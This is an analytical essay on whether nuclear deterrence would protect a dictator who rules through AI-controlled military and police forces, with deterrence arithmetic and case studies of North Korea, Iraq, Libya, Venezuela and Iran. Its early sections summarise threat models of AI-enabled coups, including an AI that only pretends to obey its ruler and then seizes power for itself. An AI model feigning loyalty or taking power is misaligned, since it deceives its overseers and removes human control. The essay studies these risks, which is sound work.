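# Nuclear weapons as protection for a one-person regime that rules through automated force

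## What a nuclear shield is and what it would have to stop

A nuclear shield is the protection from outside attack that a ruler gets from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Foreign governments that might otherwise invade his country or bomb his headquarters hold back because he could destroy one of their cities in response. For most of the nuclear age this mattered mainly to relations between states, but advanced AI could also make it important to keeping a dictator in power. If AI systems and the machines they run replaced the soldiers, police and officials who can disobey a dictator today, foreign states would be among the few who could still stop him, and a nuclear arsenal might deter them.

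A one-person regime is a state in which one ruler decides alone and no other person or body can remove or overrule him. The ruler considered here governs by automated force, meaning military and police power that AI systems and machines exercise on his orders, in place of people who might refuse. No such state exists yet, so the evidence comes from governments that fit only part of the description, such as North Korea's, which has nuclear weapons and one dominant ruler but still relies on human soldiers. These cases show how outsiders treat a nuclear-armed dictator, but not how he would fare once nobody at home could disobey him.

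### Why foreign states would matter more

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers to fire, civil servants to carry out instructions, and a workforce to pay for it all. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, argues that AI could end this dependence. It assumes AI systems that outperform the best human experts in weapons development, planning and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Rivalry between states then pushes armies to buy such systems quickly. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under growing tension with a rival orders robot soldiers, and its head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first, so when the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow him.

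A would-be dictator wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest didn't intervene. After taking power, he could replace officials, workers and finally his own supporters with machines. Strikes and civil disobedience lose most of their effect against a government that doesn't need the strikers.

This argument is based on incentives and, as Forethought acknowledges, depends on machines far more capable than those of 2025. Forethought also expects courts, legislators and the public to push for military AI that follows the law, and recommends that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. The argument further assumes that the AI would actually be loyal. Forethought raises the possibility that a system that only pretended to obey might carry out a coup and then take power for itself. A ruler who had dismissed all his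 soldiers would then have nobody to turn to.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes research on global risks, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the things that ended past totalitarian governments. Automated force, if it obeys the ruler, weakens resistance. AI might also weaken the problem of succession, since a ruler could instruct an AI system to go on pursuing his aims after his death. War, or the fear of it, would remain. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four before foreign armies took their capitals.

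The same article estimates that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench himself permanently would have about a 5% chance of succeeding. 80,000 Hours is very unsure of this number, and says it is low partly because the rest of the world would probably resist. If nuclear weapons can keep other countries from intervening, that reason for a low estimate is weaker.

### The forms of outside pressure

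Other states can put pressure on a ruler in at least seven ways. They can invade and install another government. They can attempt a decapitation strike, which is meant to kill or capture him or cut him off from his forces. They can carry out a limited attack, such as an air raid on one factory or missile base, that leaves him in office. Short of open attack, they can secretly sabotage his machines and networks, send money and weapons to rebels, blockade his ports, or impose sanctions, which are legal limits on his country's trade and finance.

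The nuclear threat works by deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. It doesn't cover all seven equally, because a ruler who destroys a stronger nuclear power's city can expect that power to destroy him. So the threat is most believable when he is about to lose everything anyway.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gave the standard account of this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, together with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. Drawing on the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, he said that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the result of a confrontation depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more about what is at stake and will run the greater risk. This limits how far an adversary can coerce a nuclear-armed state. The adversary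 can push hard over trade or a border incident, but threatening the state's territory or the survival of its government risks a nuclear war.

Invasion is well above that limit. A nuclear reply to it is plausible because a ruler facing capture has little left to protect by holding back. A decapitation strike gives him just as strong a motive but may kill him before he can act, so the threat depends on somebody or something else being ready to launch. A limited attack is harder to judge. Few rulers would trade their lives for one factory, and an attacker may count on that. But the ruler can't tell a single raid from the first hour of a war to remove him, especially if the raid hits his missiles, so even a limited attack could bring a nuclear reply.

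A threat to answer a blockade with nuclear weapons is hard to believe in the first week, but easier to believe after a year of hunger and fuel shortages, when the government is near collapse. Aid to rebels rarely offers a target worth a nuclear war, and using the weapons on the rebels would mean using them at home. Nuclear threats are least credible against sanctions. They are normally almost as hard to believe against sabotage, since the victim may not know who did it or even that anyone did. They become much more credible if the sabotage affects nuclear command and control, the people, rules and communications through which a launch order is given, checked and carried out. An intrusion there could look like preparation for a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

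Nuclear weapons don't deter milder measures such as sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations, but these measures don't necessarily work. Winter-Levy called their record against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed, and said that even this was generous. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have little ability to make it give way on what it cares about most. One likely reason is that mild pressure works partly because harsher pressure might follow, and a nuclear shield removes the harshest options.

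Automated force would change which of these threats matter most. Rebels would have no soldiers to win over. Sanctions often aim to turn a ruler's generals and businessmen against him, and this ruler might have no generals. But his machines would need chips, spare parts and electricity, so cutting off supplies could hurt him more than it would hurt a ruler today.

Automating the army changes the threat of sabotage more than any other. Forethought warns that automated military systems may share weaknesses, so that a plotter with a large lead in hacking could disable or seize many of them at once. Forethought means a domestic plotter, but a foreign intelligence service could try the same thing. A ruler without human troops could lose his whole army in an afternoon, and he might not know whom to threaten with nuclear retaliation.

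### The four conditions

A nuclear threat works against a nuclear-armed attacker only if some of the defender's nuclear weapons would survive the attack. Retaliating with those weapons is called a second strike. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) treat the threat of a second strike as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war, since whichever attacked first could expect the other to destroy it in return. They then ask whether AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, will end this deterrence.

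Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the weapons, cut the communications that carry the order, or shoot down what the enemy launches. A nuclear shield therefore needs weapons that survive an attack, communications that still work afterward, and a way to get the weapons past defenses. The fourth condition is that the attacker believes retaliation would follow.

1. Weapons survive. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, while Russia and China also rely on mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire a missile and can be moved and hidden. The United States has missiles on land, missiles at sea and bombers, so that no one method of attack reaches everything.
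2. The order gets out. Someone with authority has to learn of the attack, decide, and reach the crews. The American system for this has more than 150 parts, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country no longer exists to send any.
3. Warheads arrive. A missile from Russia or China takes under thirty minutes to reach the United States, and the defender has to find the real warhead among decoys at about twenty times the speed of sound. Missile defence has a fair chance against one missile and a poor chance against many.
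4. The threat is believed. The attacker has to think that the ruler, or whoever acts for him, really would launch.

Strength in one condition doesn't always make up for weakness in another. A hundred well-hidden missiles are no use to a ruler who cannot reach their crews. Belief differs from the other conditions because it exists only in the attacker's mind. A broken launch system still deters as long as nobody abroad knows it's broken, and an attacker who is wrongly sure he can destroy a working one won't be deterred by it.

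### How much retaliation is enough

A little arithmetic shows how strong the shield has to be. Let p be the attacker's estimate of the chance of nuclear retaliation, L the loss he would suffer from it, and G his gain from attacking, after subtracting the ordinary costs of a war. The threat deters him when

p × L > G.

Because L is enormous, even a small p can deter an attack. If the attacker values removing the ruler at a hundredth of the loss of a city, a chance of retaliation just above 1% is enough. If he values it at half, the chance must be above 50%. Where G is zero or negative, nuclear weapons make no difference because nobody wanted to attack anyway. The fact that a nuclear-armed dictator was never invaded is therefore little evidence that the weapons deterred anyone, unless someone would otherwise have invaded.

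Now suppose the order has gone out, and the ruler had N warheads before the attack. Each has a probability q of both surviving the attack and reaching its target. The chance that a given warhead fails is 1 − q. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one lands is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Warheads (N) | q = 5% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
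|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

If the regime has fifty warheads, an attacker with a 95% chance of stopping each one still faces a 92% chance of losing a city. Raising the chance of stopping each warhead to 99% lowers that risk to 39%, which hardly any government would accept. At 99.9% the risk is still about 5%, and getting it below 1% would take about 99.98%. This is why a small and rather poor arsenal can deter a far stronger state.

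The table leaves out two conditions, the order and the will to launch, because they apply to the whole arsenal and not to each warhead. If there is a 50% chance that the order gets out, the chance of retaliation can't exceed 50%, whether the ruler has fifty warheads or five thousand. The ruler's will to launch limits retaliation in the same way. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the ruler would answer a limited raid with nuclear weapons. With fifty warheads and q at 5%, the chance of retaliation is then about 9%, compared with 92% if the ruler were certain to launch.

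The formula's weak point is its assumption that warheads are lost independently of one another. Warheads share hiding places, vehicles, designs and communications, so an attacker can disable many at once with, for example, a spy's map of the tunnels or malicious code in every launcher.

Suppose an attacker thinks it 90% likely that he has found a flaw of this kind, one that would disable all fifty warheads, and that each has a 5% chance of landing if he is wrong. Each warhead's average chance is then 0.5%, and the formula gives a 22% chance that at least one lands. The correct figure is about 9%, because in nine cases out of ten they all fail together. Shared failure can also mean that a large arsenal protects much less than its warhead count suggests. A submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and sinking it would destroy them all.

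The attacker, for his part, cannot test any of this. Lalwani and Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's whole arsenal, and that trying out malicious code on the real command network might look like the start of the attack. He has to rely on models of systems that the other side has spent decades hiding. So the 90% in the example is a guess, and a leader would have good reason to question it if his advisers gave him that figure.

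Academics and American governments also have an old disagreement over L. Most academics think a partly successful attack is worth very little, because the attacker's country is ruined if a tenth of a large arsenal gets through. The attacker therefore needs to be nearly certain of destroying everything. American governments have long planned on the basis of damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty and that an attack that achieves this may be worth preparing for.

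In a war with Russia, the dispute affects only how severe the ruin would be. It could be decisive against a ruler with fifty warheads, because if each warhead's chance of getting through, q, is 1%, the expected number of hits, N × q, is one half. Whether to accept an expected loss of half a city is a political judgement that depends a good deal on what the ruler is threatening to do.

### Two rulers

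Two quite different people could end up in the position described above, and the arithmetic treats them differently.

One rules a small, poor country with tens of warheads, few places to hide them, and adversaries with better technology, including better AI. Everything in the middle of the table applies to him. He would probably also have to get his automated soldiers from abroad or build them with foreign chips, which gives suppliers leverage over him that the nuclear shield doesn't remove. Foreign states may not gain much by removing him, though. If he keeps his cruelty inside his borders, G is modest, and even a doubtful arsenal may be enough to deter them.

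The other has seized a leading AI power. According to a co-author's forum post introducing the Forethought report *AI-enabled coups*, someone trying to take over the world might do best to begin with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led on superhuman AI. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks that capturing one of the most powerful states may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

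If the country is the United States, the ruler inherits submarines and a very large arsenal, which protect him from invasion about as well as any shield can. But other governments would have far more to fear from him than from a minor dictator. They might believe that he will dominate them permanently if they wait. In that case G, their gain from stopping him, could approach L, and a threat that would deter them from attacking a minor dictator might not protect him.

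For the ruler of a large state, the nuclear weapons that matter most may be those held by other states, because the threat of a second strike would limit what he could do to them. Forethought warns that very rapid AI progress could give one country such dominance that the leaders of a coup there would in effect control the rest of the world. How far that is possible depends on whether AI could also strip the other nuclear powers of their ability to retaliate. The ruler of a large state would have a strong reason to find out whether it could, and if it could, a small state's ruler would lose the protection of his own nuclear weapons too.

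## North Korea since 1994: what its arsenal has and has not stopped

North Korea is the closest real case to a ruler of a small, poor country with tens of nuclear warheads. One man, Kim Jong Un, leads it, and his adversaries are far richer and better armed. No foreign army has invaded it since the Korean War ended in 1953, and no foreign government has bombed its nuclear sites. Its state media credit the country's "nuclear shield and sword" for this, according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*. But North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, after the regime had survived for more than fifty years without one. Judging how much the bomb protects Kim requires looking at what outsiders considered doing to his country at different times, and why they didn't do it.

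### The strike that Washington planned in 1994

In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but it delayed inspections until 1992. According to *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026), the inspectors found evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, without declaring it. North Korea refused them access to other suspicious sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. The crisis peaked in June 1994, when the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, learned that the United States had a plan to bomb Yongbyon.

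American intelligence officials thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but it had not tested one and had no missile that could reach the United States. Its artillery and rocket launchers, however, could reach Seoul, about 50 kilometres from the border. Kim Young-sam summoned the American ambassador and then sent messages to President Clinton, arguing that a war would kill countless people and destroy the South Korean economy.

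Clinton didn't attack. Kim Young-sam took the credit in his memoir, though 14 years later he privately told an American diplomat that he regretted stopping the strike. His memoir is a self-interested source, and Clinton had another reason to wait. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that month and returned with North Korea's offer to freeze its nuclear programme, which became a formal agreement in October.

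North Korea therefore had a working deterrent twelve years before its first nuclear test. Retaliation was likely and would have caused very large losses, though mainly to an ally and the American troops stationed there rather than to an American city.

Park and Kidron argue instead that a neighbour's willingness to accept the costs of a preventive war decides whether a country gets the bomb. Israel used force against the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Syria and Iran. Three South Korean presidents held office before the North's first test, and none treated force as an option. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't separate a government's willingness to bear costs from the size of those costs. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had no artillery threat to an Israeli city comparable to North Korea's threat to Seoul, and neither retaliated. South Korea's caution may simply have been a reasonable response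 to that artillery.

### From the first test to the missiles of 2017

The 1994 agreement broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006 and five more after that, the last in September 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), a briefing for American legislators.

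North Korea's first nuclear test didn't give it a usable arsenal. When Barack Obama took office in 2009, it could barely muster one nuclear weapon and had only a handful of missiles that could reach Japan, according to The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2026), a review of *Fallout* (2025), the history of American policy by former State Department official Joel Wit. For several years after the test, an attacker risked little nuclear retaliation, and none against the United States itself. Nobody attacked, so something other than the bomb must have been North Korea's main protection in those years.

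Obama's officials ended up with few options they liked. According to another review of Wit's book, Sino-NK's *North Korea's Place on the Chessboard* (2026), the most vocal people in Washington by the end of Obama's second term were intelligence officials who thought talks were futile because North Korea would never give up its weapons.

The risk of war rose sharply in 2017. North Korea flew its first two intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can cross an ocean, and then tested what it called a hydrogen bomb for such a missile. President Trump threatened "fire and fury", and American officials discussed a limited strike. The United States had a stronger motive to attack than in 1994, because its own cities were about to come within range and waiting would make an attack more dangerous, but it didn't attack. Trump and Kim met three times, starting in 2018. Their last formal summit,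 in Hanoi in 2019, collapsed because the two sides couldn't agree on how much sanctions relief North Korea should get for how much disarmament.

Wit found that past American presidents considered decapitation strikes against North Korea but dropped the idea because of the risk of nuclear or conventional war, according to Kuhn's NPR radio report *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's* (May 2026). Wit's book draws on more than 300 interviews with officials in Washington, Seoul and Beijing, according to *How America Failed to Disarm North Korea* (2025), an announcement from CISAC, a Stanford research centre.

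This is good evidence that the option was real, though officials recalling a war that never happened have some reason to remember themselves as prudent. It is weaker evidence about the bomb's effect. The risk of conventional war already existed in 1994, and the nuclear risk was added later. Either risk gave a president enough reason to stop, so the dropped plans can't show how much the nuclear weapons added.

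Wit also told NPR that the arsenal was Kim's "plan B", which he chose after failing to reach a deal with the United States. If so, Kim once thought he could be safe by other means.

### The arsenal in 2026

Nobody outside North Korea has counted its warheads, so analysts estimate the number. They first estimate how much fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) the country has made. They then make assumptions about how much each warhead needs and how much has gone into weapons.

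The most widely used estimate of North Korea's arsenal comes from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) agrees, putting the arsenal at around 50 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda wrote that too, with two colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, gave his own estimate to VOA's *핵물질 증산에 커지는 북한 핵무기고* (2026). South Korean estimates are higher, including those of the defence minister, quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026), and of an analyst at a state defence institute, in Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*.

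| Who | Warheads | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI, January 2026 | about 60 assembled, material for at least 90 | Kristensen and Korda |
| Albright, end of 2025 | about 60 to 70 | VOA |
| President Trump, August 2026 | 57 | The Korea Times |
| South Korean defence minister, August 2026 | 80 to 120 | The Korea Times |
| South Korean defence institute analyst, late 2025 | 130 to 150 | Asia News Network |

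Most of the disagreement comes from uranium. An appendix to the SIPRI chapter puts the stock of highly enriched uranium at between 330 and 1,860 kilograms. The range is wide because foreign analysts don't know how much the plants outside Yongbyon produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one bomb. By that measure, the stock would be enough for about 12 to 67 bombs if it is enriched to 90%. Skilled designers can use less uranium per bomb, and the plutonium, about 40 kilograms, would add a few more bombs.

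Albright thinks North Korea could make three to five weapons a year in about 2023 and can now make about ten. The political scientist Victor Cha believes Kim wants an arsenal the size of Britain's or France's, which each have more than 200 weapons, according to The Cipher Brief's *That Other Nuclear Nightmare*. At ten a year, starting from 60, he would reach 200 around 2040.

For the United States, the number of long-range missiles matters more than the number of warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence agencies stated in 2026 that North Korea had tested ICBMs able to reach all of the United States, but a year earlier the Pentagon's intelligence agency had credited it with only "10 or fewer" of them. The same agency thought it could have 50 by 2035. Kristensen and Korda write that there is no public evidence that North Korea has an operational nuclear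 warhead for any of these missiles. They think it has only a few hydrogen bombs, that the rest of its warheads are simpler and less powerful, and that it has no working submarine-launched missile.

An American president therefore risks losing one or a few cities to at most about ten missiles, which may not work. If each of ten missiles had a 5% chance of surviving an attack and reaching its target, the chance that at least one landed would be about 40%. The threat to South Korea and Japan is much more certain, because North Korea has well over a hundred launchers for shorter-range missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. For now, a good part of Kim's nuclear deterrent against Washington works as his artillery did in 1994, by threatening American allies.

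### Pressure that stopped and pressure that continued

Open attack is the only form of pressure North Korea has not faced since 1994. The United States planned an air strike that year, discussed another in 2017, and considered decapitation more than once, but carried out none of them. Nobody has blockaded the country's ports. Park and Kidron think a preventive strike is now hardly thinkable because it would almost certainly bring nuclear retaliation.

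Kim seems less sure that the arsenal protects him personally. According to experts in Kuhn's report, the strikes that killed Iran's leaders in 2026 alarmed him, and that March North Korea added to its constitution a plan to retaliate automatically if an attack kills its top leadership.

Covert sabotage continued after the first nuclear test. Wit's book covers covert operations against the weapons programme, and *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that Obama had ordered officials in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests. Several missiles of one type failed soon after launch in 2016, but bad engineering could explain the failures as well as sabotage could. The attacks didn't provoke nuclear retaliation, and the missiles eventually flew.

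American and South Korean forces have also kept holding large military exercises near the border, which North Korea calls rehearsals for invasion. In August 2026 Trump ordered his defence secretary to cut back the main summer exercise because he thought it sent a hostile signal (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Says Kim Jong Un "May Come" To China*). The arsenal may have influenced him, but Washington had made the same kind of concession before the arsenal existed, when it cancelled an annual exercise called Team Spirit in the 1990s to draw North Korea into talks.

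Of the pressures on North Korea, sanctions grew the most after it got the bomb. From 2006, the UN Security Council passed a series of resolutions, with Russia and China voting in favor, that restricted much of the country's trade. Kim bargained for relief in Hanoi, which suggests that the sanctions hurt. They didn't stop the arsenal from growing from about one weapon in 2009 to several dozen. Daniel Pinkston, a specialist in Seoul, told The Washington Times (2026) that the country goes short of food while its engineers and scientists work on weapons. The arsenal has not prevented this hardship or made other governments lift the sanctions.

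Other nuclear powers have eased the pressure on North Korea far more than its own nuclear weapons have alone. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that tracked sanctions violations, and eleven countries have since set up a monitoring team with no UN mandate, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of North Korea*. Later in 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence pact, and Kim sent troops to fight Ukraine. *Trump says he might meet with North Korea's Kim Jong Un* (2026) reports Ukrainian and South Korean estimates of 14,000 to 15,000 troops. The commander of American forces in Korea said in April 2025 that, in return, Russia was sharing more space, nuclear and missile-related technology.

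China has softened its stance more quietly. It still tells Washington that it wants the North disarmed, and Xi Jinping and Trump restated that goal in May 2026. But The Korea Herald's *Trump, Xi reaffirm shared goal of denuclearizing N. Korea* describes China's enforcement of sanctions as lacklustre. Three weeks after restating the goal, Xi flew to Pyongyang and praised an "invincible friendship", according to The European Conservative's *Expert Analysis Estimates Size of North Korean Nuclear Arsenal* (2026).

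The bomb may have helped the regime indirectly. Choi Yonghwan, of a think tank tied to South Korea's intelligence service, told NPR that most countries no longer believe pressure will make North Korea disarm, so they press less. This differs from deterrence, in which governments hold back because they fear retaliation. The United States, South Korea and Japan still demand complete disarmament and refuse to give North Korea the recognition it wants as a nuclear-armed state.

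Even so, Kim is less isolated than he used to be. In November 2026 Trump travelled to Asia and repeatedly offered to meet him, while North Korean media showed Kim at a ski resort and a naval university. The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026) cites experts who think Russian and Chinese support leaves him with less need to talk.

### Would the regime have survived without the bomb?

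The simplest argument against crediting the bomb is that the regime survived for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006. It was in most danger early in the Korean War, when American-led forces captured Pyongyang in October 1950 and advanced toward the Chinese border. The regime survived because China sent a very large army to drive them back. Since 1961 a treaty has committed China to defend the North. Any government thinking of an invasion has had to consider a second war with China, which would rather have a difficult neighbour than American troops on its border.

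This explanation is complicated by the nuclear protection the regime had from its allies in those decades, though it could never be sure that they would risk their own cities for it. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and the Soviet Union, which also had a defence treaty with the North until the 1990s, had them earlier. The regime may have built its own bomb partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed and China had opened relations with South Korea in 1992. The defence pact with Russia again gives Kim a second nuclear-armed ally.

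Artillery explains much of the restraint in 1994, and it remains in place. North Korea lost Soviet aid around 1991. Its founder, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, and a famine then killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The regime survived and passed power to his son without having tested a bomb. Neither artillery nor allies can explain this, and nuclear weapons are little use against hunger or a palace coup. Internal control through the police, informers and camps must therefore explain the regime's survival.

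Another possibility is that outsiders never much wanted to remove the regime. North Korea is poor, its collapse would leave others with more than twenty million people to feed, and it hasn't invaded anyone since 1950. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, made part of this argument in a speech on 13 November 2026. "He just wants to survive," he said of Kim (Mandenberg, *Marco Rubio claims Kim Jong Un is 'not expansionist'*). He added that Kim wasn't looking to invade Japan or China, and contrasted him with Iran's leaders, who he said want to expand. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, had recently called the North's nuclear weapons its ultimate defensive weapons.

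The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Rubio's remarks raise security concerns* calls both assessments complacent because the North now routinely threatens South Korea, Japan and the United States with these weapons. It suggests that the two governments are playing down the danger to get talks with Kim.

Rubio's statement also served to defend a war against Iran, by explaining why the United States treated the two countries differently. Even if true, it explains why Kim built the weapons and doesn't show that they have kept him in power. Similarly, American intelligence agencies' finding that Kim sees the arsenal as a "guarantor of regime security" describes his beliefs. If Rubio is right that Kim threatens nobody's territory, even a weak deterrent would be enough.

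The case for the bomb rests on what changed after the Cold War. North Korea's allies became less reliable, American weapons became far more accurate, and the United States showed that it would overthrow governments it disliked. The record from 1953 to 1990 can't show that guns and geography would have been enough after that. In 2026 the United States also attacked Venezuela and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons, while Trump was offering Kim a meeting. In August Trump gave Kim's 57 warheads as a reason that their good relationship was "a good thing", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026).

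But the nuclear programme also created much of the danger that the weapons now ward off. Washington considered striking the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 and the missiles in 2017, and without a nuclear programme it would have had fewer reasons to plan a strike. The bomb probably protects Kim from an attack on the bomb itself, and it makes a decapitation strike much riskier than it was in 1994. There is little evidence that it prevented an invasion, because artillery and China already made invading very dangerous and few governments wanted to do it. A new ruler with fifty warheads but no nearby city to threaten and no powerful ally would be relying on the warheads alone, and North Korea's history does not show whether that would be enough.

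### What Kim still needs people for

Kim's power at home depends on many people. According to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), his army has 1.3 million men, mostly with Cold War equipment, and his air force's main fighter first flew in 1955. Soldiers man the guns that threaten Seoul. A 2013 law reserves the final order to use nuclear weapons for Kim, but he still needs scientists to build the missiles and crews to move them on mobile launchers and fire them. Any of these people could refuse, defect or join a plot, and his nuclear weapons do nothing to stop them.

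North Korean soldiers have also died for Kim Jong Un's alliance with Russia. NPR described him opening a museum and cemetery in 2026 for the men killed in Russia's Kursk region, and scooping earth onto a grave while their families watched. Even a dictator with tight control has to show such families that he values their sacrifice. A ruler with automated force could avoid this by lending an ally machines instead of soldiers.

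The North Korean case is therefore a fair guide to how foreign governments weigh an attack on a nuclear-armed dictator, but not to how long he would last. Even the lesson about foreign governments may not hold for a ruler who relies on automated force. In the 1990s some American officials expected the North Korean regime to collapse on its own, which made it easier to wait. If a ruler's machines left no prospect of a coup or a revolt, governments that feared him could no longer wait for his regime to fall and would have more reason to attack early.

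## Rulers attacked without the bomb: Iraq, Libya, Venezuela and Iran

North Korea's state media argue that a nuclear deterrent protects the country from the fate of Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who had no nuclear weapons when foreign forces attacked them. In 2026, foreign forces attacked two more rulers without the bomb. American troops seized Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January, and an Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, in February. Bloomberg Opinion columnist Karishma Vaswani predicted, in a piece carried by NDTV, that Kim Jong Un would now see autocrats without nuclear weapons as "sitting ducks".

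Whether Kim would be right depends on the attackers' motives and on what they destroyed, because in Venezuela and Iran the government survived after its leader's rule ended.

### Iraq and Libya

Saddam Hussein had a serious nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, and UN inspectors dismantled what remained of it after he lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 2002 the American government said that he had restarted it and also held chemical and biological weapons. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later to disarm Iraq and remove Saddam. American investigators then searched the country and found no weapons stockpiles. They concluded that he had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, hoped to resume it one day, and had kept outsiders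 guessing about his weapons largely to deter Iran. This uncertainty may have deterred Iran, but it also helped the American government argue for war.

The invasion opened with a decapitation strike. American aircraft and missiles hit a farm near Baghdad where the CIA believed Saddam was spending the night, but he survived. Human Rights Watch later counted fifty such strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, none of which killed its intended target. Ground troops took Baghdad within three weeks but didn't find Saddam until December, hiding in a hole near Tikrit. By then his government had been gone for eight months and the occupation authority had dissolved his army. The new Iraqi government hanged him in 2006.

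Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme voluntarily. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, he agreed to hand over the centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) and the warhead design he had bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Much of the equipment was still in crates, and Libya was years away from a bomb. In return, Washington lifted sanctions and restored diplomatic relations.

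In February 2011 Libyans revolted and parts of the army changed sides. As Gaddafi's troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation. France, Britain and the United States started bombing, and NATO took over the campaign. Within a month the leaders of those three countries wrote that they couldn't imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. Rebels captured Tripoli in August. In October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled the town of Sirte, and rebel fighters caught and killed him.

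In the 2003 deal Gaddafi gave up crates of parts, not a working deterrent. Had he kept them, he would have had eight years to build one before the 2011 uprising. With even a few bombs he might have kept NATO's aircraft out of the war, though he would still have faced the rebels. The Libyan war is therefore a weaker guide to a ruler with an automated army, whose forces couldn't defect and who would probably face no rebel army for foreign aircraft to help.

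### Venezuela and Iran

Maduro had no nuclear weapons programme. The United States presented its campaign against Venezuela as a fight against drug trafficking, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Operation Southern Spear* notes that his capture sharpened doubts about the campaign's true aim. On 3 January 2026, after a series of airstrikes, American forces landed in Caracas, seized Maduro and his wife, and flew them out to face criminal charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maduro Captured, Indicted After US Airstrikes on Venezuela* (2026). They captured him within four minutes of landing. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026) reports that no American soldier died and that the force was back over the sea by 3:29 a.m. Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government.

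A Venezuelan bomb might have made the United States reconsider sending the helicopters. Once they had landed, the bomb would have helped Maduro very little, because he had hardly enough time to reach a missile crew in the four minutes before his capture and couldn't give a launch order afterward.

Khamenei had a large nuclear programme but no weapon. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said the objective was to end Iran's ability to project offensive power outside its borders (The Washington Times, 2026). President Trump's public aims went further. He called Khamenei's death the "single greatest chance" for Iranians to take back their country (Gambrell, Toropin and colleagues, 2026). At a press conference in November, he and Vice President Vance gave a third reason, stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon (JNS, *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable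 to me'*, 2026).

Israeli missiles hit Khamenei's compound in central Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of 28 February. They also killed the defence minister and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force (Williams, *Thought they'd never be caught*, 2026). The Israelis said the opening strikes also killed a current and a former head of the nuclear programme (Washington Examiner, *How the Iran conflict was launched*, 2026). The defence analyst Bruce Bennett writes in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (2026) that the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties that day, but Iran's governing structure survived.

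A week later Iran named Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who was wounded in the strike, as supreme leader. The two sides signed a ceasefire memorandum in June, but the United States resumed heavy airstrikes on 8 July and later turned to economic pressure, according to *Washington administration debates targeting Iran’s leaders* from TASS, the Russian state news agency. In early December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement. The American navy was blockading Iran's ports, and a Revolutionary Guards officer said there were "clear, specific" plans to respond, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*.

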